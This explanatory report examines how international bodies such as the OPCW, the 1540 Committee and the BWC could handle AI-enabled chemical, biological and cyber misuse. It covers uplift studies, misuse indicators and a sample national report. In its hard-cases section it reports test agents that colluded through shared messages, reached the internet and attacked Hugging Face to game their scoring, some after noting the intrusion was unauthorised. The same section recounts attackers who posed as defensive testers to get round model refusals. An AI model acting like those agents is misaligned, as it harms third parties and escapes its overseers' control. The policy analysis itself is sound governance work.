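# International assistance and reporting bodies for AI-enabled chemical, biological and cyber misuse

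## What an assistance and reporting body is

An assistance and reporting body is an international body that collects information from states and arranges help for them, but cannot punish states that do not cooperate. Governments already run such bodies for chemical and biological weapons, and they discuss cyber security in a looser process at the United Nations. Most of these arrangements predate chatbots and the newer concern about AI-enabled misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to prepare or carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

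Suppose police in a small country seize a laptop and find long conversations with a chatbot about making a toxic gas. The owner belongs to a local group that has rented a workshop. Nobody has been harmed. The police have no chemist who can judge whether the plan would work, the hospitals have no antidotes, and the company that runs the chatbot is on another continent. The government needs someone to report this to and someone to ask for help, probably within days.

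One obvious place to ask for help is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons. OPCW's *Article X Assistance and Protection Against Chemical Weapons* lists three grounds on which a member can claim emergency help: someone has used chemical weapons against it, someone has used riot control agents against it as a method of warfare, or a state's forbidden activities threaten it. Until the group attacks, the country in the example does not plainly meet any of them. The third comes closest, but it covers only threats from states, and this threat comes from a local group. If the group released its gas, the country could invoke the first ground, which applies whoever the attacker is. The OPCW's Director-General would then have 12 hours to pass the request to states that had volunteered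 help, and 24 hours to open an investigation. Before an attack, the country can still ask for expert advice on improving its protection, which the OPCW provides within its resources.

A government can also ask for help from the 1540 Committee of the UN Security Council in New York. The committee follows up Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act under the authority of a state. The local group fits that description. The government writes to the committee's chair, and the committee passes the request to states and organisations that offer help. The committee does not itself investigate or prosecute, according to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*. In mid-March 2026 the post of chair was vacant and Council members were still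 negotiating over who should fill it, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

Neither body could make the chatbot company hand over the rest of the group's conversations. The government would have to ask the company for them, or ask the authorities of the country where the company is based.

### What a state may refuse

International security bodies do five kinds of work, which people often confuse. They differ in what a state may refuse and what happens if it does.

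Reporting means giving a body information, either in a periodic report on a state's laws, facilities and measures or in an alert about a particular incident. How freely a state may refuse depends on the wording of the requirement. In *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), the Council "decides" that all states shall pass certain laws, which binds them, but only "calls upon" them to report what they have done. A state that never reports can expect only reminders and offers of help with drafting. Eight states had never reported as of August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes reporting mandatory by using the word "shall". Members must, for example, send the OPCW information every year on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons, and a member that withholds it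 breaches the treaty.

Assistance is help that a state receives only if it asks. The Convention uses the word narrowly, for protection against chemical weapons: detectors, protective and decontamination equipment, antidotes, and advice on using them. Here it also covers work such as drafting a law. States' obligations to provide assistance vary. The Security Council only "invites" states to offer it, while members of the Convention undertake to provide it. Each member must choose at least one of three ways to do so: paying into a voluntary fund, agreeing with the OPCW to supply help on demand, or declaring what help it could send. A member that cannot deliver what it declared must still provide help of some kind, though Article X sets no penalty for failing to do so.

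Capacity-building happens before anything goes wrong and should leave a country better able to prevent, detect and respond to misuse. The OPCW ran 97 such activities for 2,765 experts in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes an April 2026 meeting where more than 40 people from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions worked on a national plan for Security Council resolution 1540. A government can decline this help without objection, but its customs officers then remain untrained. Its neighbours may be harmed too, since traffickers can route goods through whichever territory is easiest.

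Verification means that an independent body checks whether a report or commitment is true, often on site. States have less freedom to refuse it. The OPCW carried out 229 inspections in 2024, 200 of them at industrial plants. Members accepted these inspections when they joined and cannot lawfully opt out. *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC), explains that any member may also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, although none did so in 2024. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no such inspections, and its members deal with suspicions by consulting one another. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this allowed the Soviet Union to run a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

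Enforcement means penalizing those who break a commitment. For example, the Security Council's committee on North Korea acts on information about alleged violations and designates people and entities for sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)*. The Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for measures against members that do not comply, and Syria lost some of its rights and privileges under the treaty that way. The target of enforcement has no right to refuse it, and can only comply, bear the penalty or try to evade it.

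An assistance and reporting body takes in reports, arranges assistance and supports capacity-building. It may check something if a state invites it to, but it has no enforcement role.

### The existing bodies

The BWC, which bans biological weapons, has a small support unit instead of an inspectorate. The unit recently held its first joint training with the OPCW. Cyber security has no comparable treaty body. UN members have agreed on broad norms of responsible state behaviour and affirmed that international law applies online. *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a 2024 case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reports that members had not fully agreed on what a state must do to show that it complies.

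These bodies differ in funding and duration as much as in powers. The OPCW's members approved spending of about €82.9 million for 2026 (OPCW, 2025). The 1540 Committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, but the UN disarmament office depends on voluntary contributions for its work supporting the resolution, according to UNODA's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*.

| | 1540 Committee | OPCW | BWC and its support unit | UN process on cyber security |
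|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Security Council resolution of 2004, binding on all states | Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Treaty of 1972 | Norms agreed by UN members, not a treaty |
| Membership | The Council's 15 members | 193 states | More than 180 states | Open to all UN members |
| Staff | Up to nine experts; six in post in March 2026 | Permanent secretariat with its own inspectors | A handful of people, no inspectors | No inspectorate |
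| Reporting duty | States "called upon" to report; updates encouraged | Binding declarations and yearly information | Information exchange that relies on states' willingness | No binding duty |
| Assistance function | Passes requests to those who offer help | Advice, training, equipment and emergency help | Training and support for national measures | Capacity-building is a subject of the talks; states arrange the help |
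| Power to compel | None of its own | Inspections and measures against member states; none over AI developers | None | None |
| Main sources | United Nations; Security Council Report | OPCW; Wasil and colleagues | Wasil and colleagues | Stimson Center |

No body in the table covers chemical, biological and cyber attacks together. If the group on the laptop had been planning to shut down a power grid, the government could not have used either of its two addresses. Even the older rules on chemical and biological weapons do not clearly cover AI. Resolution 1540 requires controls over "related materials", which include technology useful for designing weapons, but only if a treaty, multilateral arrangement or national control list already covers it. On a plain reading, an AI model falls under those controls only if one of these instruments covers it.

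### Resolution 1540: a binding duty, a cooperative committee

The 1540 Committee seems at first not to fit the definition, because the resolution it oversees is binding. The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace and allows the Council to bind every member state and impose sanctions. The resolution requires states to outlaw the acquisition and use of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors, secure dangerous materials, police their borders and control exports.

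The 1540 Committee's experts keep a matrix for each state, which is a table of the steps the state has taken. An "X" in a field means that the state has done something relevant, not necessarily that it has fully met its obligation. A blank means only that nobody has supplied or found any information, and it carries no penalty. The Stimson Center points out that the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted. They also may not tell a state how best to carry out Resolution 1540. They travel to help with national plans only when invited, and the 1540 Committee (2025) reported four such visits.

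The experts have no enforcement powers, and the committee's members restrict them further. The committee approves the experts' proposals under a no-objection procedure, so a single member government can block them. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia argued that others were trying to stretch the experts' mandate, and it wants the committee to direct them strictly.

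So the committee fits the definition, even though the duty behind it is compulsory. The power to punish stays with the Security Council, which said in the resolution that it might take "further decisions". Some states complained in 2004 that the Council was legislating for the whole world, which suggests that they took the obligation seriously. By March 2026, 185 states had filed a first report, and some of them may have done so because a Chapter VII resolution backed the request. A purely voluntary scheme for AI would lack that backing, so the 1540 figures probably make its prospects look better than they are.

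### The OPCW: inspections for states, invitations for AI developers

The OPCW is much more than an assistance and reporting body, because it has inspectors, binding declarations and the means to act against members. It also inspects private companies, which own most of the industrial plants on its list. The companies admit the inspectors because their governments joined a treaty that covers certain chemicals and the places that make them.

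A company that trains AI models typically makes no such chemicals and runs no such plant. Sofi (2026), a public policy researcher, explains in the opinion piece *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that the OPCW therefore cannot oblige such a company to submit its model tests for outside review, disclose what its staff found when they tried to misuse the model, or consult the OPCW before releasing a new version. Sofi is arguing for mandatory disclosure and has an interest in making the gap look wide, but the OPCW's own advisers do not describe a narrower one. Their working group on AI made 16 recommendations in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), none of which would require a developer to respond to the OPCW. The group recommended that the OPCW keep a list of vendors whose AI tools plan chemical syntheses and "attempt to raise awareness" of the risks among them. It also recommended that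 the OPCW identify signs of misuse for national authorities to watch for, such as unusual patterns of queries on those platforms, and train member states to recognise them.

The OPCW is an inspectorate for its member states, with sanctions in reserve, but an assistance and reporting body for AI developers, which it can only ask, inform and advise. The label "assistance and reporting body" therefore describes an organisation's relationship with a particular group more than the organisation itself. A government could narrow the gap between these powers by requiring developers on its territory to report and then passing on what it learned, but the power to compel them would belong to that government and apply only there.

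The small country with the laptop has a strong reason to report because it wants help. The chatbot company may see more risk than benefit in telling a foreign government what its product did. A state that quietly tolerates the group next door has even stronger reasons to stay silent, and none of the bodies in the table can penalize it for withholding information about a chatbot. This raises the question of what assistance and reporting can achieve without penalties for silence.

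## What counts as AI-enabled misuse

Suppose the police who seized the laptop report it to an international body, and the chatbot company separately reports the same user's account. Unless both mean the same thing by misuse, the body will add together reports that aren't comparable. A case counts as AI-enabled misuse only if someone acted on purpose, an AI system contributed, and the aim was a chemical, biological or cyber attack.

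The definition requires purpose, so it excludes accidents. A chemist who follows a model's bad advice and fills a laboratory with toxic fumes has not misused anything, even if the effects look the same as those of an attack. The OPCW's working group on AI also counts mistakes, ignorance and lack of expertise as misuse. That may suit an organisation that promotes chemical safety as well as disarmament. But it would distort comparisons for a body that passes reports between governments, because a country that reported ten accidents would look more dangerous than one that reported a single deliberate poisoning.

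Most ordinary crime falls outside the definition because it involves no AI, or no attack of the relevant kind. A swindler who gets a chatbot to write love letters commits fraud but does not break into anyone's computer. If the letters trick a hospital clerk into giving up a password, the swindler is preparing a cyberattack and the definition applies. A body that accepted every such case would receive more than it could handle, so it would probably need a threshold of seriousness as well. It would also need to exclude trivial help, since someone who asks a chatbot for train times to the target has technically used AI to prepare an attack. It seems sensible to count only help with something the attack depends on, such as choosing a method, writing code or working out why a step failed.

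Legitimate research is harder to separate from misuse, because the work itself can be identical. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic's note on its restrictions on one of its Claude models, gives two examples. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Such research is called dual-use because it can serve good or bad ends. Only the aim distinguishes it from preparation for an attack, and the aim is often unclear from a chat log. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know this and make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

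### Measuring uplift

A person can misuse a chatbot even if its answers are useless. Misuse is therefore distinct from uplift, the term researchers use for how much more a person can do towards an attack with an AI system than with other available means, such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. A model that repeats what anyone can find online gives an attacker almost no uplift, however alarming its answer looks.

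Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for a model, are a poor guide to uplift, or how much an AI system helps an attacker. Leading models already outscore experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but these benchmarks don't test whether an attacker would misunderstand the answers or mishandle the samples. To measure uplift directly, researchers need to compare two similar groups of people, one with the AI system and one without, on a task that resembles real misuse but is safe to give to participants.

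Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. Each worked alone on five tasks that together serve as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no protocols, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

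The models did not help on the main measure, which was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are limited evidence, though. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results are consistent with anything from a three-quarters fall in the success rate to a 2.6-fold rise.

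The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis devised after the results were in, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI access made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. However, both groups rated YouTube above any single model, and the AI group's confidence in the models' usefulness fell between the second week and the last. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, which a novice is unlikely to notice.

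These findings do not set a ceiling for later models, and Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case. Participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with four hours of training in how to use them. Newer tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences, and people are getting more practice with chatbots. The trial also excluded trained biologists, who can spot a bad answer and ask a better question. In one respect, it probably overstates what novices could do, because the researchers simplified some of the steps and supplied a fully equipped laboratory, while a real attacker would have to find the room, equipment and materials.

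### The newest assessments

Developers' recent assessments of biological misuse are more worrying. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else", which is uplift in the sense used here. In June it had already judged that Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it ran with no safeguards. It did not think the model could help people make novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

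Some of the evidence behind such judgements comes from exercises with experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's results for its November 2026 model, Mythos 5.2. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were. These estimates by participants and graders are weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, but they concern a current model and skilled users, and the Boston trial covered neither. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stays below the company's threshold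 for novel weapons, but doubts that this kind of exercise would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

The evidence is thinnest for chemistry. Anthropic's June judgement treats chemical and biological weapons together, so it is hard to tell how much of the concern is about chemistry. The OPCW's working group cites a well-known study in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The study does not show that anyone could make the molecules, or how much more the software would help a poisoner than a textbook would.

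The models' own abilities are clearest in cyber, partly because developers can test them on real software. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in its safety rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published, and it rediscovered 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The test measures a capability that also helps defenders such as Mozilla, which has been using Claude models to find and fix flaws in Firefox. Still, a model that needs no guidance between the instruction and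 the result could help an unskilled attacker a great deal.

Government assessments support the same conclusion but provide less evidence about uplift. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations, according to OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI, 2026). US intelligence agencies judged in their 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states probably run active offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that some actors might want AI's help, but it does not measure how much help they would get.

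### What leaves a trace

Chemical, biological and cyber misuse leave different evidence for investigators. Someone making a chemical weapon normally has to buy ingredients and equipment and find a place to work, and suppliers and neighbours may notice. Someone making a biological weapon may need less, since organisms multiply, but still needs a starting sample and a place to grow it. Customs officers and police already know how to look for these physical traces.

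Automation could make misuse harder to trace. Some laboratories now let customers order experiments online and have machines carry them out. The OPCW's working group points out that a customer who combines such a service with AI planning tools could, in principle, have a complex molecule made without handling the ingredients. Purchase records would then be incomplete evidence, and investigators would also need the laboratory's logs of who ordered what.

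A cyberattack that leaves no physical trace can still leave a detailed digital one. When intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, its staff recovered a log of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they used AI to reconstruct the attack from the log in hours instead of the usual days. They identified which systems and passwords the intruder had touched, and concluded from the speed and pattern of the actions that an AI agent was at work. They could not determine which model it was or who was behind it.

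In all three fields, the best evidence that an AI system contributed is usually in the conversation records of the company that ran the model, not with the victim or the police. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no such records. In the earlier laptop example, the police were unusually lucky to find the materials and the conversations in the same raid.

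### The OPCW group's proposed indicators

In March 2026, the working group suggested four signs to start the OPCW's list of misuse signs, and workshops with national experts to develop them. It did not estimate how often innocent people would show each sign, which matters a great deal because innocent people vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose 100,000 people use a chemistry platform and ten of them are planning an attack. If nine of the ten show some sign, and one in a hundred innocent users does too, the platform will flag nine attackers and about 1,000 innocent people.

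The likely rate of false alarms differs a good deal between the four:

- Someone acquires or makes toxic chemicals, chemicals listed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or new variants of them, "without legitimate context". Few innocent people would show this for the most tightly controlled chemicals. Many ordinary industrial chemicals are toxic, however, so for those everything depends on the context, which an official has to go and find out. The sign also says little about AI, since a poisoner with a textbook would show it too.

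- Someone sends unusual queries to a platform that plans chemical syntheses. Innocent users probably do this all the time. A toxicologist asks about poisons for a living, a drug designer may ask about toxic structures in order to avoid them, and anyone who starts a new project will suddenly ask about different things. Elsewhere the group describes a narrower version, repeated or escalating high-risk requests, which should catch fewer of them.

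- Someone sends sensitive queries through an anonymised connection. Companies have good reason to hide what they are working on from competitors, and some people hide their identity online as a matter of habit. Among users with commercial secrets this may be common, while a careless attacker might not bother.

- Someone rapidly develops new precursors, the chemicals from which others are made. This is a fair description of what AI-assisted drug discovery is for. In its fuller version the group adds that the work lacks a clear commercial or research justification, and without that addition the sign would flag a large part of a legitimate industry.

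Anthropic's experience in biology gives a rough idea of the scale of the problem. The company launched Fable 5 with filters that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model, because it preferred false alarms to a catastrophe. In August 2026 it retrained the filters to let through more harmless requests, and diverted biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. So Anthropic later considered most of what the first filters caught safe to answer, including questions about symptoms and laboratory results. Those filters were broad on purpose, and a better-designed sign would produce fewer false alarms. But a national authority that adopted the second or fourth of the OPCW group's suggestions unchanged could expect similarly many.

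The group wants national authorities to use the list, but usually only the platform's operator can see queries and anonymised connections. A government would need the operator to watch for these signs and pass on what it found, and the OPCW can only ask operators to cooperate. For now, the signs seem best suited to prompting a question to the user. If an authority sent every match abroad as a report of suspected misuse, most of the reports would be about chemists doing legitimate work.

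### Hard cases

A student might ask a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body, then why one attack killed more people than another, and then something the chatbot refuses to answer. The student might then rephrase the question several times to get around the refusal. This is not misuse if the student only wants to know, though it looks bad and may break the company's terms of use. But an attacker could begin with the same conversation. A step towards an attack, such as an order for materials or a question about a particular building, would change the assessment. A body that collected only reports of conversations would see few such steps, and many of its reports would be about curious students.

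A security specialist who attacks a company's network to find its weaknesses does what a criminal would do, but with the owner's permission. This case is easier than the student's because the permission is usually in writing and someone can check it, although AI companies' automatic filters cannot verify it. Fable blocks such testing by default, and Anthropic asks organisations that need it to apply for access to Mythos. Hugging Face had a similar problem while investigating an intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. The staff finished the analysis with an open-weight model on their own machines.

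Attackers can exploit this resemblance. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. This counts as AI-enabled misuse because somebody directed the operation and a model did much of the work. It counts even if the people involved were government employees, because the definition covers any person or group, whereas Resolution 1540 deals only with non-state actors. A body without enforcement powers would learn of state operations from victims and AI companies, since the state responsible has no reason to report itself. If the operation involved chemical or biological weapons, the body could cite a treaty. For cyber operations, governments have agreed only on norms, and many of them run intrusions of their own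 that they would object to seeing listed as misuse.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the hardest case to classify because nobody ordered it. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. The agents were part of an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit security flaws in practice software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents stuck on these tasks left each other messages in a shared software store, got onto the internet through it, and looked for ways to cheat.

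METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI's first statement, in July, had described them as hunting for the test's solutions. Many could already produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to also check how they got those answers. The scorer had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents continued even after noting in their reasoning that breaking into another company was probably not authorised.

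The agents did real damage, obtaining passwords, internal access and some private data, and an AI system supplied all the skill. But no person at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face, and the company describes the agents' actions as ones "that no human directed". Under the definition used here, the incident was therefore a serious accident rather than misuse. OpenAI did tell its models to attack things, weaken their safeguards and miss warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. This conduct may amount to negligence, which is a good reason to hold a company responsible but is different from intending the attack.

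By contrast, an AI-generated entry in the AI incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, titled *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), classifies the break-in by the harm the AI system caused, regardless of intent. That works well for counting harms, but a body concerned with misuse also needs to know the intent, because a malicious group calls for police work, while a faulty test calls for better containment.

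As AI agents become more independent, intent will be harder to establish. Someone might tell an agent to raise money by any means, then deliberately ignore it while it hacks into a bank and steals money. It seems right to treat the theft as deliberate if the person could see what the agent was doing and let it continue. Otherwise, any attacker who used an agent could claim that the harm was accidental.

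Victims cannot wait to report a break-in until they know whether it was misuse. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July and reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July. During those four days, anyone reading the evidence would reasonably have suspected misuse, and other companies needed the warning whatever the cause. A reporting body would therefore have to accept alerts based on suspicion, mark the intent as unknown, and reclassify them later.

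## Reports and alerts by states

A body that collects both periodic reports and incident alerts needs different arrangements for each, because alerts are more urgent. Hugging Face's warning in July 2026 was valuable because other companies could still check their systems for the same intruder, whereas a reader loses little if a description of a country's criminal law arrives a month late. Periodic reports need a clear form, a deadline and someone with time to read the answers. For alerts, the body needs a duty officer available at all hours and prior agreement on which incidents are urgent enough to contact that officer at night. Governments have decades of practice with periodic reports on chemical and biological weapons, but almost none with alerts about AI.

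### A national report under Resolution 1540

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) called on every state to send a first report within six months on the steps it had taken, or intended to take, to carry out the resolution.

Marenia, an invented country, has a small chemical industry and one university laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. Its foreign ministry is the national contact point, the office that sends and receives reports, and it writes to the ministries of justice, health, trade and the interior. The justice ministry replies with the numbers of the relevant legal articles, and customs replies that its officers are vigilant. After some months the foreign ministry compiles the replies into a report, which Marenia's mission in New York submits to the 1540 Committee.

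The committee's experts then sort the text into the fields of their matrix. In the part on criminal law, the rows are the acts that states must outlaw, such as making, acquiring, transporting or using a weapon, or helping or paying someone else to do so. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons each have one column for whether a law exists and another for whether it carries penalties. Other parts cover secure storage, borders and exports. The experts fill gaps using legislation databases and what Marenia has told other organisations. They send the draft to Marenia for comment and publish the final version if Marenia consents.

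Article 212 of Marenia's penal code bans the possession of biological weapons, so Marenia gets an X for that ban in the matrix. The matrix is fairly reliable on which laws exist, since anyone can look up article 212, but it is a poor guide to how they are applied in practice. Marenia's police may never have opened a case under the article, and the experts cannot ask them without an invitation.

All but eight states have submitted at least one report, but a two-page letter from 2004 counts as much toward that total as a thorough survey from last year. Most states first reported within a few years of the resolution, before any government was thinking about chatbots. The resolution sets no date for updates, so readers should first check how old a national report is.

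### Yearly declarations under the BWC

Members of the BWC exchange declarations every year. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures because they are meant to reassure other members that a country's biological work is peaceful. Members agreed on them at a review conference in 1986. The treaty does not mention them, so a government that skips a year does not violate any of its articles.

States send each year's return to the BWC's support unit by 15 April of the following year. Marenia would report the name of its university laboratory, who funds it, the floor area of its high-containment rooms and the kind of work it does, along with any research into defence against biological weapons. Other forms cover unusual disease outbreaks, the publication of research, relevant laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine factories. A government with nothing new to declare can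 tick a box to say so.

In 2025, 113 members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), roughly six in ten, submitted an annual return. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 74 of them restricted it to other governments, so outside researchers can read the returns of only 39 countries, about a fifth of the membership. The BWC total isn't directly comparable with the 185 first reports under Resolution 1540, because the BWC count restarts each January and the 1540 count is cumulative. If the 1540 Committee counted only the states that had reported in the past year, its figure would probably be much lower than the BWC's.

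The support unit collects and circulates these returns, but nobody is responsible for checking them. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange, in 1987, but left out its secret weapons programme. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992 on the form for past programmes, and the United States has complained ever since that the admission was incomplete. Nobody knows how accurate the typical return is today, because outsiders cannot read two-thirds of the returns and governments rarely discuss one another's in public.

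### Declarations that inspectors check

When OPCW inspectors visit a chemical plant, they compare the government's declaration with the plant's equipment and records. The OPCW also checks what members declare about their weapons. After Syria joined in 2013, OPCW specialists tested its declaration against documents, interviews and samples. By late 2024 they had raised 26 issues, 19 of which remained open, and Syria had amended its declaration many times in response to their questions. The BWC has no equivalent body to check the forms its members submit, so a similar declaration there could have gone uncorrected.

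Inspection works best for things that stay in one place. If Marenia reported that it had a team for testing AI models, an inspector could confirm that the team existed and sit in on a test, but could not confirm that nobody in Marenia was using an open-weight model at home to plan an attack. A report on AI would consist largely of laws, offices and skills, so a lack of inspectors would matter less than it would for stocks of nerve agent. It would still matter, because a government that wants to look responsible will overstate what it can do, and one that hopes for free equipment may understate it.

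### What an AI entry would contain

Much of what a state might report about AI misuse would fit in the 1540 matrix and the BWC forms, although neither was designed with AI in mind. Resolution 1540 already obliges states to punish anyone who assists a non-state actor in developing a chemical or biological weapon, which should cover an accomplice who knowingly supplies a plan obtained from a chatbot. The resolution also calls upon states to "work with and inform industry" about its legal obligations, and a government could describe its dealings with AI developers under that heading. A 1540 report does not cover cyberattacks, so Marenia would have to volunteer that information.

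The table shows one row of such a report, with each field on its own line. Synthesis providers are companies that make DNA or RNA to order, which a customer might use to assemble part of a pathogen.

| Field | Marenia's answer | How another government could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | Penal code, article 212: making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, and helping or financing anyone who does, "by any means". Computer Misuse Act, section 4: breaking into computer systems. No offence specific to AI. | Read both laws; ask for the number of prosecutions |
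| Responsible office | National Cyber Security Centre, with a duty officer at all hours. Passes chemical cases to the police laboratory and biological ones to the health ministry. | Ring the number at night |
| Testing capacity | Cyber: two analysts who can run published tests on open-weight models. Chemical and biological: none; relies on results from developers and other governments. | Ask for the date and subject of the last test |
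| Laboratories | One licensed for dangerous pathogens. The licence requires staff vetting and access logs. No rule on experiments that an AI system plans or runs. | Compare with Marenia's BWC declaration |
| Synthesis providers | None in the country. Importers need not use a supplier that screens orders. Draft rule due in 2027. | Read the draft; ask importers which suppliers they use |
| Help wanted | A lawyer to finish the draft rule; training for two chemists. | Not needed |

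The most useful answer in the table is probably the "none" under testing capacity, because other governments can see from it what to offer. On a yes-or-no form, Marenia could truthfully have ticked "yes" because it has two cyber analysts, and this gap would not have been recorded. Similarly, under laboratories, an X for "licensing law" would not show that a rule on automated experiments is missing.

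In a country with synthesis providers, the field for them would need more detail. Most companies compare orders with a list of regulated pathogens and toxins. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that these lists vary between providers and do not suit new or engineered sequences, whereas AI models trained on biological data could help estimate what an unlisted sequence does. A government should therefore state whether its providers screen orders and which method they use. Marenia, which has no providers, could more simply require its importers to buy from members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of synthesis companies that already screens customers' orders under a common protocol.

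These answers would go out of date at different speeds. A yearly update is enough for the answer about the penal code, but the duty officer's number has to be right every day, and a test result may mean little once developers have released stronger models. Marenia should also leave out details that would help an attacker choose a tool, such as which dangerous questions a model answered correctly.

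### The US plan to verify the BWC with AI

Governments could also use AI to read one another's reports. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The administration gave few details.

Some of this is feasible and would be useful. Software could translate the yearly declarations, put them into a common format, and compare them with public budgets, purchase notices, patents and scientific papers. If Marenia's laboratory normally published ten papers a year and suddenly published none, or began buying far more equipment for work with dangerous pathogens, the software would flag the change for a human analyst. It might also help small governments fill in the forms, which could raise the number that file on time.

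If an analyst asks Marenia about the missing papers, Marenia can reply that its leading scientist has retired, and the analyst cannot check whether that is true. BWC members may request consultations with one another or complain to the Security Council, and the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation into an alleged use of biological weapons. None of these procedures gives anyone a routine right to enter a laboratory because a program has flagged it. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, verification depends on an agreed process for collecting, providing, analysing and following up information. AI improves the analysis, but the other steps depend on members' consent, which they have withheld since the 1970s. The last big attempt to agree on such a process collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft agreement. Members set up a new working group in 2022,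 but by its seventh session, in December 2025, it had only draft reports that recommended creating another group on compliance and verification.

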